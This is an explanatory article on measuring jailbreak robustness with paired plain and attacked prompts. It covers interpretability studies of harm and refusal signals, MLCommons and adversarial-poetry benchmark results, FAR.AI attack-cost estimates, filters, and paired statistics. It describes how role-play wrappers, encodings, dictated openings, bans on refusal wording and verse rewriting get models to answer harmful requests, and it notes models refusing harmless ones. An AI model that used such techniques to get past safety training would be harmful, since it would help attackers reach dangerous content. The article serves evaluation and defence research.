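# Using paired plain and attacked prompts to separate refusal knowledge from refusal robustness

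## What a plain and an attacked version of one request can reveal

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. Some users try to get around this training with prompts known as jailbreaks. Researchers often study jailbreaks by sending a model the same harmful request twice, once stated directly (the plain prompt) and once transformed by a jailbreak (the attacked prompt), and comparing the two responses.

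If a model answers an attacked prompt, that response alone doesn't show why. The model may never have learned to refuse the request, in which case the attack had no refusal to overcome. Or it may refuse the plain version, and the attack got past that refusal. The response to the plain prompt separates these cases. It gives evidence about refusal knowledge, which is what a model has learned about which requests to refuse. The response to the attacked prompt gives evidence about refusal robustness, which is how well a refusal survives changes in how the request is presented.

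### Safety training, refusals and jailbreaks

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. They then train it to follow instructions and add safety training, often by rewarding responses that human raters or another model prefer. A refusal is a response that declines the request. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack using a pair of prompts. The attacker wants an on-topic response to a prompt P, which asks for something the model has learned to avoid, and submits a modified prompt P′ to get it.

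Many attacks add a wrapper, meaning text around the request that assigns the model a role, tells a story or dictates the format of the response. Others encode, translate or reword the request itself. A pair is informative only if the harmful aim is the same in both versions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) holds the harmful objective fixed and varies only whether the attack is present. Wrappers meet this condition easily because they can contain the request word for word. But rewording can remove most of the harm from a request, in which case a model that answers has not necessarily failed.

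Newer safety training does not always aim for refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, describes training that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits, for instance by giving general information and leaving out the actionable part. A response can therefore be safe without being a refusal, and OpenAI now scores many of its safety tests by the rate of safe completions.

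A refusal may also come from outside the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor an interaction and block the main model from responding when they detect a potentially dangerous request. To the user, such a block can look like a refusal by the model. To find out what the model itself has learned, testers have to switch such safeguards off, as OpenAI did for the jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

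### How a model produces a response

A model processes and generates text in tokens, which are often short words or fragments of longer ones. For each token, the network computes a hidden state, which is a list of typically several thousand numbers. A stack of layers updates these states one layer at a time, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens, so a late token's state can reflect much of the text before it.

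The model generates its response one token at a time. It uses the hidden state of the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. Each token therefore affects which tokens are likely to follow. A response that opens with an apology will probably decline the request, and one that opens with cheerful agreement will probably answer it, because such openings usually continue that way in the model's training text.

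Chat models also process some tokens that the user never types. A fixed format, the chat template, places markers after the user's message to show that the response comes next. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared what hidden states encode about a request's harmfulness with what they encode about refusing it. In a LessWrong summary of the same title, they report that removing the markers after the instruction made models refuse harmful instructions much less often. Some of the computation behind a refusal thus seems to happen after the model has read the whole request and before it starts its response.

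A researcher with access to a model's hidden states can look for a signal of harm in them. One simple method is to average the states separately over many harmful prompts and many harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a new prompt's position along it serves as a score. Most such studies use models with downloadable weights because they need access to the internals.

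### Three senses of refusal knowledge

Researchers use at least three tests of whether a model "knows" that it should refuse a request, and the tests do not always agree. The behavioural test is whether the model refuses the plain prompt. The verbal test is whether it calls the request harmful when asked. The internal test is whether its hidden states carry a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

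A model can have an internal signal that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. Zhao and colleagues sorted instructions by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them, then compared the model's hidden states. At the end of the user's instruction, the states grouped by harmfulness. At the end of the whole prompt, after the template's markers, they grouped by whether the model refused, so harmful instructions that the model accepted resembled harmless ones. They also found that further training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal signal of harm. That model would fail the behavioural test on plain prompts but still pass the internal test.

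Models also sometimes refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues found cases in which the internal signal correctly marked a request as harmless but the model refused it anyway. A refusal of a plain prompt is therefore weaker evidence that the model recognized harm than it seems, because the model may be reacting to a word or topic that often occurs in harmful requests.

A model's stated judgement of whether a prompt is harmful can differ from its decision to refuse, because asking for a judgement changes the task. Zhao and colleagues appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless instructions and altered the hidden states while the model processed them. The answer changed from no to yes when they pushed the states along the harmfulness direction, but generally stayed no when they pushed them along the refusal direction, which makes a model decline ordinary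 requests. In these models, the answer therefore depends on something other than the tendency to refuse.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, suggests that moral knowledge and refusal are partly separate because they develop at different stages of training. The study followed OLMo-3, an open model whose developer released versions saved throughout training. The model's internal representation of moral content formed during pretraining, while the direction that governs refusal developed mostly in later training and had only a weak forerunner in the pretrained model. Removing that direction cut refusals from 25% of test prompts to none but barely changed a measure of moral judgement (0.73 against 0.75). The most detailed causal tests cover only this model, and Llama-3.1-8B seemed to draw on broader moral content when refusing, so the degree of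 separation probably varies between models.

Researchers can often extract information from a model's hidden states that plays no part in producing its response. Finding an internal signal therefore does not show that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

### The four outcomes of a pair

Suppose a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) labels each response as a refusal or not. Each pair then has one of four outcomes. The following table gives invented results for 200 harmful requests, each sent to the same model in a plain and an attacked version.

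| | Refuses attacked prompt | Does not refuse attacked prompt | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Refuses plain prompt** | 115 | 65 | 180 |
| **Does not refuse plain prompt** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The model refuses 180 of the 200 plain prompts (90%) and 120 of the 200 attacked prompts (60%). If refusals are the only safe responses, this difference of 30 percentage points is the resilience gap that some benchmarks publish. The 65 requests in the upper right are refusal reversals, where the model refused the plain prompt but not the attacked one. They make up 36% of the 180 refusals that the attack could have reversed.

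The gap and the reversal rate differ because the gap lets changes in opposite directions cancel. Written out, it is

(115 + 65)/200 − (115 + 5)/200 = (65 − 5)/200 = 30%.

The difference between the plain and attacked refusal counts equals the number of refusals lost minus the number gained. The 115 requests that the model refuses in both versions and the 15 that it never refuses don't affect it. If a study reports only the 90% and 60% refusal rates, readers can't tell how many refusals were lost or gained. The model failed to refuse 20 plain prompts, so the attack could have produced from 0 to 20 new refusals and from 60 to 80 reversals. The reversal rate would then be between 33% and 44%, and finding the exact figure requires the results for individual pairs.

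A model may refuse some requests only when they are attacked, even though the attack is meant to prevent refusal. Some of these new refusals are due to chance, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt on different runs. According to Maple and colleagues, others may occur because developers train a system to recognise the look of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even when its content is benign. Such refusals raise the attacked refusal rate without showing that the model recognised the request inside the wrapper. They can also occur among the 115 requests that the model refuses both ways, but the table does not distinguish them. To find them, researchers use the same wrapper with a benign counterpart, a harmless request that matches the harmful one in topic, form and requested output.

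An attack success rate, the share of attacked prompts that draw a harmful response, can include the 15 requests that the model never refuses. If all 80 non-refusals here were harmful, the rate would be 40%, but the attack was not needed for 15 of them. Current models also fail on some plain requests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors did.

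A second model could also refuse 60% of the attacked prompts but only 62% of the plain ones. The two models would look equally weak if tested only on attacked prompts. The second model's refusal rate drops just two points under attack, so it mostly needs to learn which requests to refuse. The first already refuses most of the plain prompts but loses many of those refusals under attack.

It makes sense to begin a study of robustness with the requests that the model refuses in plain form. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) do this in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* because role-play can reverse only a refusal that exists. They split those requests by whether the role-play wrapper reverses the refusal, and compare the model's internal states between the two groups. They count harmful compliance separately, since a response that is not a refusal may still be harmless or useless.

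### Rival explanations of a reversal

A reversal establishes that the attack changed the response. It leaves open how, and at least three explanations fit the same pair of responses.

The model may not have recognised the harm in the attacked version. An encoding or an elaborate rewording could remove the features that normally mark the request as harmful while leaving the model able to follow it. If so, the internal signal of harm should be strong for the plain prompt and weak for the attacked one, and the model should tend to call the attacked prompt harmless when asked. Reversals should also be most common where the attack disguises the request, and restating the hidden request in ordinary words should restore the refusal.

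Alternatively, the model may have recognised the harm but failed to act on it by refusing. The signal of harm would then remain strong at the request, while the signal of refusal would be weak just before the response begins. If asked, the model might well call the attacked prompt harmful. The strongest evidence would come from restoring only the internal state associated with refusal, without changing the prompt. If the model then refuses, the wrapper probably interfered with the link between recognition and response. Chowdhury and colleagues report this pattern for role-play wrappers, including the effect of the intervention, in models small enough to study in detail.

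The remaining explanation is that the model was going to refuse until the opening words of its response displaced the refusal. An attack can cause this by dictating how the response must start. If this explanation is right, the signals of harm and refusal should be present at the end of the prompt, and the outcome should depend heavily on the first few tokens of the response. Changing the opening while keeping the prompt fixed should be enough to switch the response between refusing and answering. Research on shallow safety alignment, meaning safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, develops this idea.

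Real attacks do not always fit one of the three accounts. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in two models under three successful attacks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attack that gave the model a persona left the harm signal high and the refusal signal low, as one would expect if recognition failed to trigger refusal. Disguising the request as computer code lowered both signals, so the attacked prompts resembled harmless ones. Rewording the request lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, which does not fit the simple form of any of the accounts. Once the model began responding, both signals were strong under the persona and rewording attacks, but it kept answering. Under the rewording attack, the model therefore failed to recognise the harm when it finished reading the prompt but recognised it a few words into its response.

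The further observations are not decisive either. Asking a model about a prompt gives it a new prompt, so its answer may not reflect what happened when it responded to the original. A weak signal along one direction does not prove that the information is missing, since it may be elsewhere in the hidden state. The case for an explanation is much stronger when behaviour, questioning and internal measurements all support it.

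### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Much of this debate goes back to a 2023 proposal by Wei and colleagues that jailbreaks exploit two failures of safety training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called this a prominent hypothesis and aimed to refine it.

The first failure is competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. The wrapper may ask for an agreeable opening, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation, or it may forbid the phrases that refusals normally contain. The request itself need not be disguised. If this explanation is right, a similar wrapper that does not create this conflict should leave the refusal in place.

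Wei and colleagues tested this with 32 harmful prompts, taken from material that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models. They labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. When they sent the prompts unaltered as a control, GPT-4 refused 94% of them and Claude v1.3 refused all of them, so most of the answers under attack can be read as reversals. GPT-4 answered 22% of the prompts when a wrapper told it to begin with an agreeable opening, and 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. It answered 25% when given rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and none when those rules were inverted. The second contrast is more convincing, because the first is a difference of seven answers to two, and Claude v1.3 answered none of the prompts under either opening.

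Mismatched generalization is the other failure. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that its safety training did not cover. Reversals should then depend on the form of the request and require a model capable enough to understand it. A less capable model would give a confused response instead of refusing or answering. Wei and colleagues found this difference when they wrote the prompts in a standard text encoding and asked for output in the same encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of the prompts and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, and 91% of its responses were unclear. They concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem and could make it worse, because each new ability lets a model understand requests in another form.

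This account also implies that training against one kind of attack may do little against others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the study, and there was evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Yet at least one other attack succeeded for each of the 32 prompts. The model also refused a harmless control request placed in the same role-play wrappers, so it refused the role-play attacks partly because of how the wrappers looked. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra address this problem by drawing half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak sets from an attacker model that had supplied no training data.

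The choice of requests affects what a pair can reveal. For the study's larger set of 317 prompts, Wei and colleagues kept only requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer when plain. The lower row of the four-outcome table is therefore empty by design, and every successful attack is a reversal. Their strongest combination of attacks succeeded on 93% of these requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude v1.3. These figures are striking evidence of weak robustness, but they don't measure how many harmful requests the models would have answered without any attack.

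The two failures do not match the three explanations of a reversal one to one. Competing objectives could mean that, before the response began, instructions in the wrapper outweighed a harm the model had recognised, or that a dictated opening displaced the refusal afterwards. Mismatched generalization most naturally suggests that the model did not recognise the harm, but it would also cover a model that recognises the harm in an encoded request and has never learned to refuse requests in that form. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

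## Benchmarks that test each request with and without an attack

Wei and colleagues used plain prompts mainly as a control, to check that models refused the requests without an attack. With a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that can be run on many models, researchers can score every request with and without an attack and publish the difference.

Several datasets from 2024 already contained plain and attacked prompts. SALAD-Bench added attacks to part of a large collection of harmful questions, and SORRY-Bench varied its unsafe requests by, for example, translating them, encoding them or making their wording more persuasive. WildJailbreak, a safety training dataset, included harmful and harmless prompts in both plain and attacked form. Results from such datasets are hard to compare. Maple and colleagues point out that SALAD-Bench and SORRY-Bench sort harms differently, and that jailbreak benchmarks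 with plain prompts have generally scored those prompts against a definition of harm that the researchers wrote for that one study.

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks with companies and universities, instead built its jailbreak benchmark on AILuminate, a safety benchmark it already ran. AILuminate has its own prompts and its own standard for what counts as a harmful response.

### The first version

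Goel, Parrish and colleagues presented version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark in *AILuminate Security* (October 2025). They sent 1,200 public AILuminate prompts, covering twelve hazard categories, to 39 open-weight text models. They then applied every type of attack in the benchmark to every prompt and sent the attacked prompts to the same models. A language model labelled each response as violating or non-violating. For responses to attacked prompts, they also gave this model the plain prompt to make the underlying request clear.

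The headline measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe-response rate on plain prompts − safe-response rate on attacked prompts.

The models responded safely to 79.89% of the plain prompts and 60.07% of the attacked ones, a gap of 19.8 percentage points. Every model did worse overall under attack, and 35 of the 39 dropped at least one level on the benchmark's five-level grading scale. However, for every type of attack but one, at least one model responded safely more often with the attack than without it.

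### Choosing and attacking the requests in version 1.0

An intermediate version, 0.7, classified attacks by how they work but included no test results. Version 1.0 followed in October 2026, with a more elaborate way of choosing requests. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 AILuminate practice prompts on 12 models. They kept a prompt only if at least two models responded unsafely, which they took as evidence that it could draw out harmful content. Within each hazard category, they ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had responded safely and kept the top 75. Two people then picked 24 of those, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to transform.

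This produced 264 requests, 24 in each of eleven categories. The twelfth AILuminate category, specialised advice on subjects such as medicine and law, was excluded because the standard allows a full answer there as long as it carries a disclaimer, and an attacker would have little reason to jailbreak a model just to remove a disclaimer.

The screening excluded any request that at least 11 of the 12 models handled safely, so the benchmark leaves out the requests that models refuse most reliably. Among the rest, the ranking favours requests that most models still handle safely. The unsafe rate on the plain versions of these 264 requests could therefore be quite different from the rate for harmful requests in general.

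MLCommons took its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The team chose the settings for each attack by trying different ones on about 15 other prompts and three models, and keeping the most successful. It replaced any attacked prompt in which the transformation had failed or was incomplete. The team implemented twelve attacks but scored only eleven, because the automated judge could not handle the other one. MLCommons keeps the attacked prompts secret, partly so that developers cannot train models on them.

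### One scoring standard for both versions

The same standard applies to plain and attacked prompts. Each response gets a score from 0 to 2 on two scales. *Legitimization* is how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and *enablement* is how much it helps someone carry the behaviour out. In nine of the eleven categories, a response violates the standard if it scores 2 on either scale. In the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the enablement score counts.

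The two scales measure different failures. A response might condemn a crime and then give usable instructions for it, which would score 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement. A clear refusal scores 0 on both. If an attack makes the model respond in code or a foreign language, the judge tries to decode the response and scores its meaning. The judge in version 1.0 is a group of language models, and it makes enough mistakes that Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise.

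Under this standard, a response also counts as safe if the model misunderstands an encoded request and writes something irrelevant. The gap therefore measures changes in safety, and only indirectly measures changes in refusal.

### Results by hazard

Across eight open-weight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% on attacked prompts. The safe-response rate therefore fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. Results differ widely between hazards, which the following table lists in order of their unsafe rate on plain prompts.

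| Hazard | Unsafe, plain (%) | Unsafe, attacked (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
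| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |

The plain failure rates range from under 2% to over 20%, but the attacked rates all fall between about 15% and 23%, so most of the variation in the gap comes from the plain prompts. Violent crimes has the largest gap because the models almost never failed on those requests without an attack. Its attacked rate is below average. If MLCommons had published only attacked rates, violent crimes and sexual content would look almost the same, at 16.67% and 17.67%. The plain rates show that the models had a much stronger tendency to respond safely to violent crimes requests than to sexual content requests.

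Maple and colleagues similarly interpret the pattern as showing that attacks have the most refusal behaviour to bypass on the hazards that models refuse most often when the request is plain. They also write that the attacks repackage a request so that the models no longer recognise it. The benchmark records only responses, so it does not establish that the models fail to recognise the request.

The gap also leaves the number of reversals uncertain, because new safe responses can offset lost ones. If the reversal rate is calculated over all safe plain responses, with every request weighted equally, the totals imply that attacks turned between 8.5% and 21% of safe responses into unsafe ones. The range for violent crimes is about 15% to 17%, narrow because attacks had few unsafe plain responses to turn safe. The range for sexual content is zero to 22%. Sexual content, the only hazard with a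 negative gap, could therefore have a higher reversal rate than violent crimes, which has the largest gap.

### Results by attack and by model

Attacks that used role-play or ready-made templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, and those that placed the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct instructions to override the rules and small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, only slightly above the 11.08% for plain prompts.

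This contrast suggests that current models lose more of their safe behaviour when an attack provides a context in which answering seems appropriate than when it changes how the request looks. It fits a competing-objectives account better than one in which unfamiliar text falls outside safety training. But Maple and colleagues note that the low rate for encodings may also occur because some models cannot decode the request, as GPT-3.5 Turbo could not in Wei and colleagues' tests. Harmless responses from such models are weak evidence about their safety training.

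Differences between models were larger still. MLCommons grouped the models by number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The three models with no more than 31 billion parameters had an average gap of about 21 points. Among the five larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, and GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Since the overall average was 7.57 points, the five larger models must average close to zero, and the overall average describes neither group well.

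There is too little evidence to conclude that larger models are more robust. Each group is tiny, and MLCommons had also used one of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, to generate one attack and choose settings for the attacks, which may have inflated that model's gap. The negative gaps might reflect real robustness, or they might come from confused models, misjudged responses or refusals triggered by how a jailbreak looks.

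### Why the two versions do not form a trend

The overall gap fell in a year from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0. The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions, so Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as rapid progress.

The results for violent crimes show how much these choices matter. Models responded unsafely to 24.82% of the plain prompts in that category in version 0.5, and to 1.56% in version 1.0. Safety training may have improved, but version 1.0 also selected its requests partly by how many models responded safely to them. The mix of models also had a large effect on the gap. In version 1.0, a few large models with gaps near or below zero lowered the average. The three smaller models had almost the same gap as the 39 models tested a year earlier in version 0.5.

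Comparing patterns within each version is safer than comparing overall levels. In both versions, sexual content had the highest unsafe rate on plain prompts and the smallest gap between plain and attacked prompts. To measure progress over time, MLCommons would need to run the same requests and attacks on old and new models and score all the responses with the same judge.

### Harmful requests in verse

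In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (November 2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested a single kind of attack, rewriting requests as verse. They sent 25 models from nine providers 1,200 AILuminate prompts in ordinary prose and a verse version of each. Three language models voted on whether each response was unsafe.

Unsafe responses rose from 8.08% for prose to 43.07% for verse. Even if every request that got an unsafe response in prose also got one in verse, at least 38% of the requests answered safely in prose must have been answered unsafely in verse. The attack used a single message and was not tailored to a particular model, so a change of style was enough to defeat much of the safe behaviour these models showed on plain prompts.

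The pairs also distinguish models that score similarly on plain prompts. Qwen3-Max's rate of unsafe responses rose from 2.93% in prose to 55.44% in verse, while Claude Opus 4.1's rose from 2.01% to 5.45%. Mistral AI's Magistral Medium already responded unsafely to 22.92% of the prose prompts, and its rate rose to 77.19% in verse. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate in verse, at 0.60% compared with 2.27% in prose.

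Model size had no consistent effect. In the GPT-5 family, the unsafe rate for verse was 6.14% for the full model, 3.73% for mini and 1.47% for nano, the smallest. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may sometimes fail to work out the request in a poem. But the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models had a higher unsafe rate than the larger one, 23.26% against 8.94%.

Pairs are harder to match with verse than with a wrapper, because verse rewords the whole request. The team discarded the poems that had left their original hazard category, fewer than 1% of the total, and acknowledged that some drift in meaning was unavoidable. A poem can stay in the same category and still ask for something vaguer or less harmful. Some apparent reversals may therefore be answers to a milder request, though this seems unlikely to explain most of a 35-point gap.

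The larger gap also does not prove that verse is a stronger attack than those in the MLCommons benchmark. Bisconti and colleagues treat their prose prompts as a baseline shared with version 0.5, but they found 8.08% of responses unsafe, while Goel and colleagues had found 20.11%. The two studies tested different models and used different judges, so their gaps are not directly comparable.

The study is better known for an average success rate of 62%, which comes from 20 poems that the researchers wrote by hand on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The published results include no prose versions of these requests, so readers cannot tell how many of the successes were reversals. The 62% also cannot be compared with the 8.08%, which comes from a different set of requests.

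### The gap and the cost of breaking a system

An attacker can choose the most effective attack, so an average across attacks can hide a serious weakness. Suppose two models respond safely to every plain prompt, and a benchmark uses ten attacks. The first model fails on every request under one attack and resists the other nine. The second fails on a different tenth of the requests under each attack. Both have an average gap of 10 points, but an attacker who finds the one effective attack can get the first model to answer every request in the benchmark.

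Averages also depend on how many weak attacks a benchmark includes. Goel and colleagues observed that a few attacks had a major effect on their scores, and that giving less effective attacks equal weight dampened this effect. They did not intend the gap between scores with and without an attack as an assessment of risk, partly because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures how hard it is to find an attack that works reliably. The researchers tested four leading models with 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They assembled 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one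 of these domains. An attack succeeded only if the model gave specific, usable help with the harmful task. This test is stricter than the MLCommons standard, under which treating harmful behaviour as acceptable can be enough.

| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random | Universal attacks among 500 expert-designed | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
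| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, explains that the last two costs are statistical lower bounds. If a universal attack on these models exists, someone searching in the same way would probably have to spend more than that to find it. The estimates do not cover attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues left these out because they are expensive, although they can be especially effective against robust models.

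Subject experts partly disagreed about how harmful or workable the chemical and explosives requests were, so Timm and colleagues also sent those requests without an attack. Every model refused almost all of them and judged them harmful when asked. The low cost of attacking Grok and Gemini in those domains therefore reflects weak robustness.

Testers can also measure the effort in time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The institute had still broken every system it tested, so a test of whether a jailbreak exists would not have shown that improvement.

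The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers newer models but uses a different measure, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and developers can block suspicious accounts, but the calculation shows that an attacker may not need many attempts even when the success rate per attempt is low.

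### Models and deployed systems

For FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues accessed the models through the developers' own services, where providers usually add defences such as filters to the model's safety training. The leaderboard therefore compares complete systems, which is appropriate for estimating what an attacker would face, but it cannot show how much of the difference between Claude and Grok comes from training.

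Filters can make a resilience gap either smaller or larger. The following invented figures are for one model whose training never changes.

| System | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, attacked | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| With a filter that detects common jailbreaks | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| With a filter that detects plainly worded harmful requests | 2% | 30% | 28 points |

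The first filter removes the gap even though the model itself is as easy to jailbreak as before. The second makes the system safer on plain prompts and no less safe under attack, yet the gap grows. In that case, some of the plain-prompt refusals that appear to reflect the model's refusal knowledge come only from the filter.

The MLCommons method requires only a prompt and a response, so it can test both bare models and systems with added safeguards, which Maple and colleagues expect to do better. Version 1.0 tested open-weight models on a commercial hosting service, so the gaps between its plain and attacked scores reflect what the models learned in training more closely than FAR.AI's costs do.

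The poetry study mixed the two situations. Bisconti and colleagues used each provider's default safety settings for both closed and open-weight models, so filters may have contributed to the low rates of unsafe responses from Anthropic and OpenAI models. Filters are unlikely to explain all of OpenAI's result, because its GPT-OSS 120B, which anyone can run without the company's filters, gave unsafe responses to only 8.94% of the verse prompts, compared with an average of 43.07%.

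Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a safety index with explicitly different test conditions for closed and open-weight models. The company tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers, because it wants to reproduce what a motivated attacker could do with each. This comparison is sensible for someone choosing a product. Running the same prompt pairs on one model with its filters on and then off would be more useful for learning about safety training, but outside researchers can seldom do this with a closed model.

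## Statistical and scoring errors in the measured gap

Two tests of the same model with the same safeguards can produce different resilience gaps. Some of the difference is chance, because each test uses a limited number of requests and a model can respond differently each time. Results also depend on which requests researchers include, how many attempts they allow and what they count as a failure. Any of these choices can produce a gap when the attack had no effect, or hide a real one.

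### Testing for a change within pairs

McNemar's test is the standard test for paired yes-or-no results. It compares the number of pairs that changed in one direction with the number that changed in the other. In the invented example of 200 requests, the model lost 65 refusals under attack and gained 5. If the attack had no overall effect, losses and gains should be about equally common. The test statistic is

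(65 − 5)²/(65 + 5) = 3,600/70 = 51.4.

If losses and gains were equally likely, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 51.4 is very strong evidence that the attack reduced refusals. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, gives a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which lowers the result here to 49.7. The correction matters more when few pairs change.

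The test can distinguish results with identical totals. Suppose another attack lowers refusals from 180 to 170. If the model lost 12 refusals and gained 2, the statistic is 7.1, which is good evidence of an effect. If it lost 30 and gained 20, the statistic is 2.0, which could easily arise by chance. A test that treats the plain and attacked results as two unrelated samples gives about 2.3 in both cases.

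Pairing also reduces the number of requests a study needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 comparisons between language models, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. This ratio grows with the correlation between the two sets of results. In the 200-request example, the correlation is only about 0.24, so an unpaired test would need about 1.3 times as many requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish paired differences and their standard errors whenever they compare models, and this advice also suits comparisons between plain and attacked prompts. MLCommons has not published the paired counts that McNemar's test needs.

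### Repeated attempts and comparable success rates

Even with paired prompts, collecting only one response to each prompt can exaggerate the reversal rate. Suppose a model refuses every request 90% of the time, whether the prompt is plain or attacked. The attack would have no effect, yet 10% of the refused plain prompts would seem to reverse. Just as many prompts would change from compliance to refusal, so the average gap would be zero. Researchers can measure this background rate by sending each plain prompt twice and counting how often the model refuses the first time but complies the second. A better method is to collect many responses to each version and compare the refusal rates.

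The way researchers combine repeated responses can matter more than the attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared when they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). Conceptual coherence requires a study to specify what counts as success, what range of harmful requests its prompts represent and what the attacker can do, including how many attempts are allowed.

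They show that a well-known comparison fails this condition. An earlier study reported that its attack, which varies the settings a model uses to pick each token, succeeded on 89% of requests, while GCG, an established attack, succeeded on 31%. The study generated 392 responses per request for its own attack and scored the one that a separate model rated most harmful, but it generated only one response per request for GCG. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The two figures therefore measure different things and can't show which attack is better.

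Repeated attempts also make plain prompts look much more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a setting that made its responses highly random. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one response as a success. In the earlier study that supplied these prompts, the best attack on this model had succeeded on 88% with about 50 attempts, while plain prompts had succeeded on 31% with one attempt. The attack's advantage is 57 percentage points if the plain prompts get one attempt, but only about 5 if they get 50. The second figure is approximate because the judges differed slightly. A resilience gap is hard to interpret unless both versions of a request get the same number of attempts and the researchers combine the responses in the same way.

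### Many attacks on the same request

Benchmarks often apply many attacks to each request, which creates more data but not as much more information as it seems. If 24 requests each undergo 11 attacks, the result is 264 attacked prompts. A request that succeeds under one attack is likely to succeed under others too, so these prompts are not 264 independent tests. The effective number is roughly

264/[1 + (11 − 1)r],

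where r is the correlation between results for the same request. With r = 0.3, the 264 prompts are worth about 66 independent ones.

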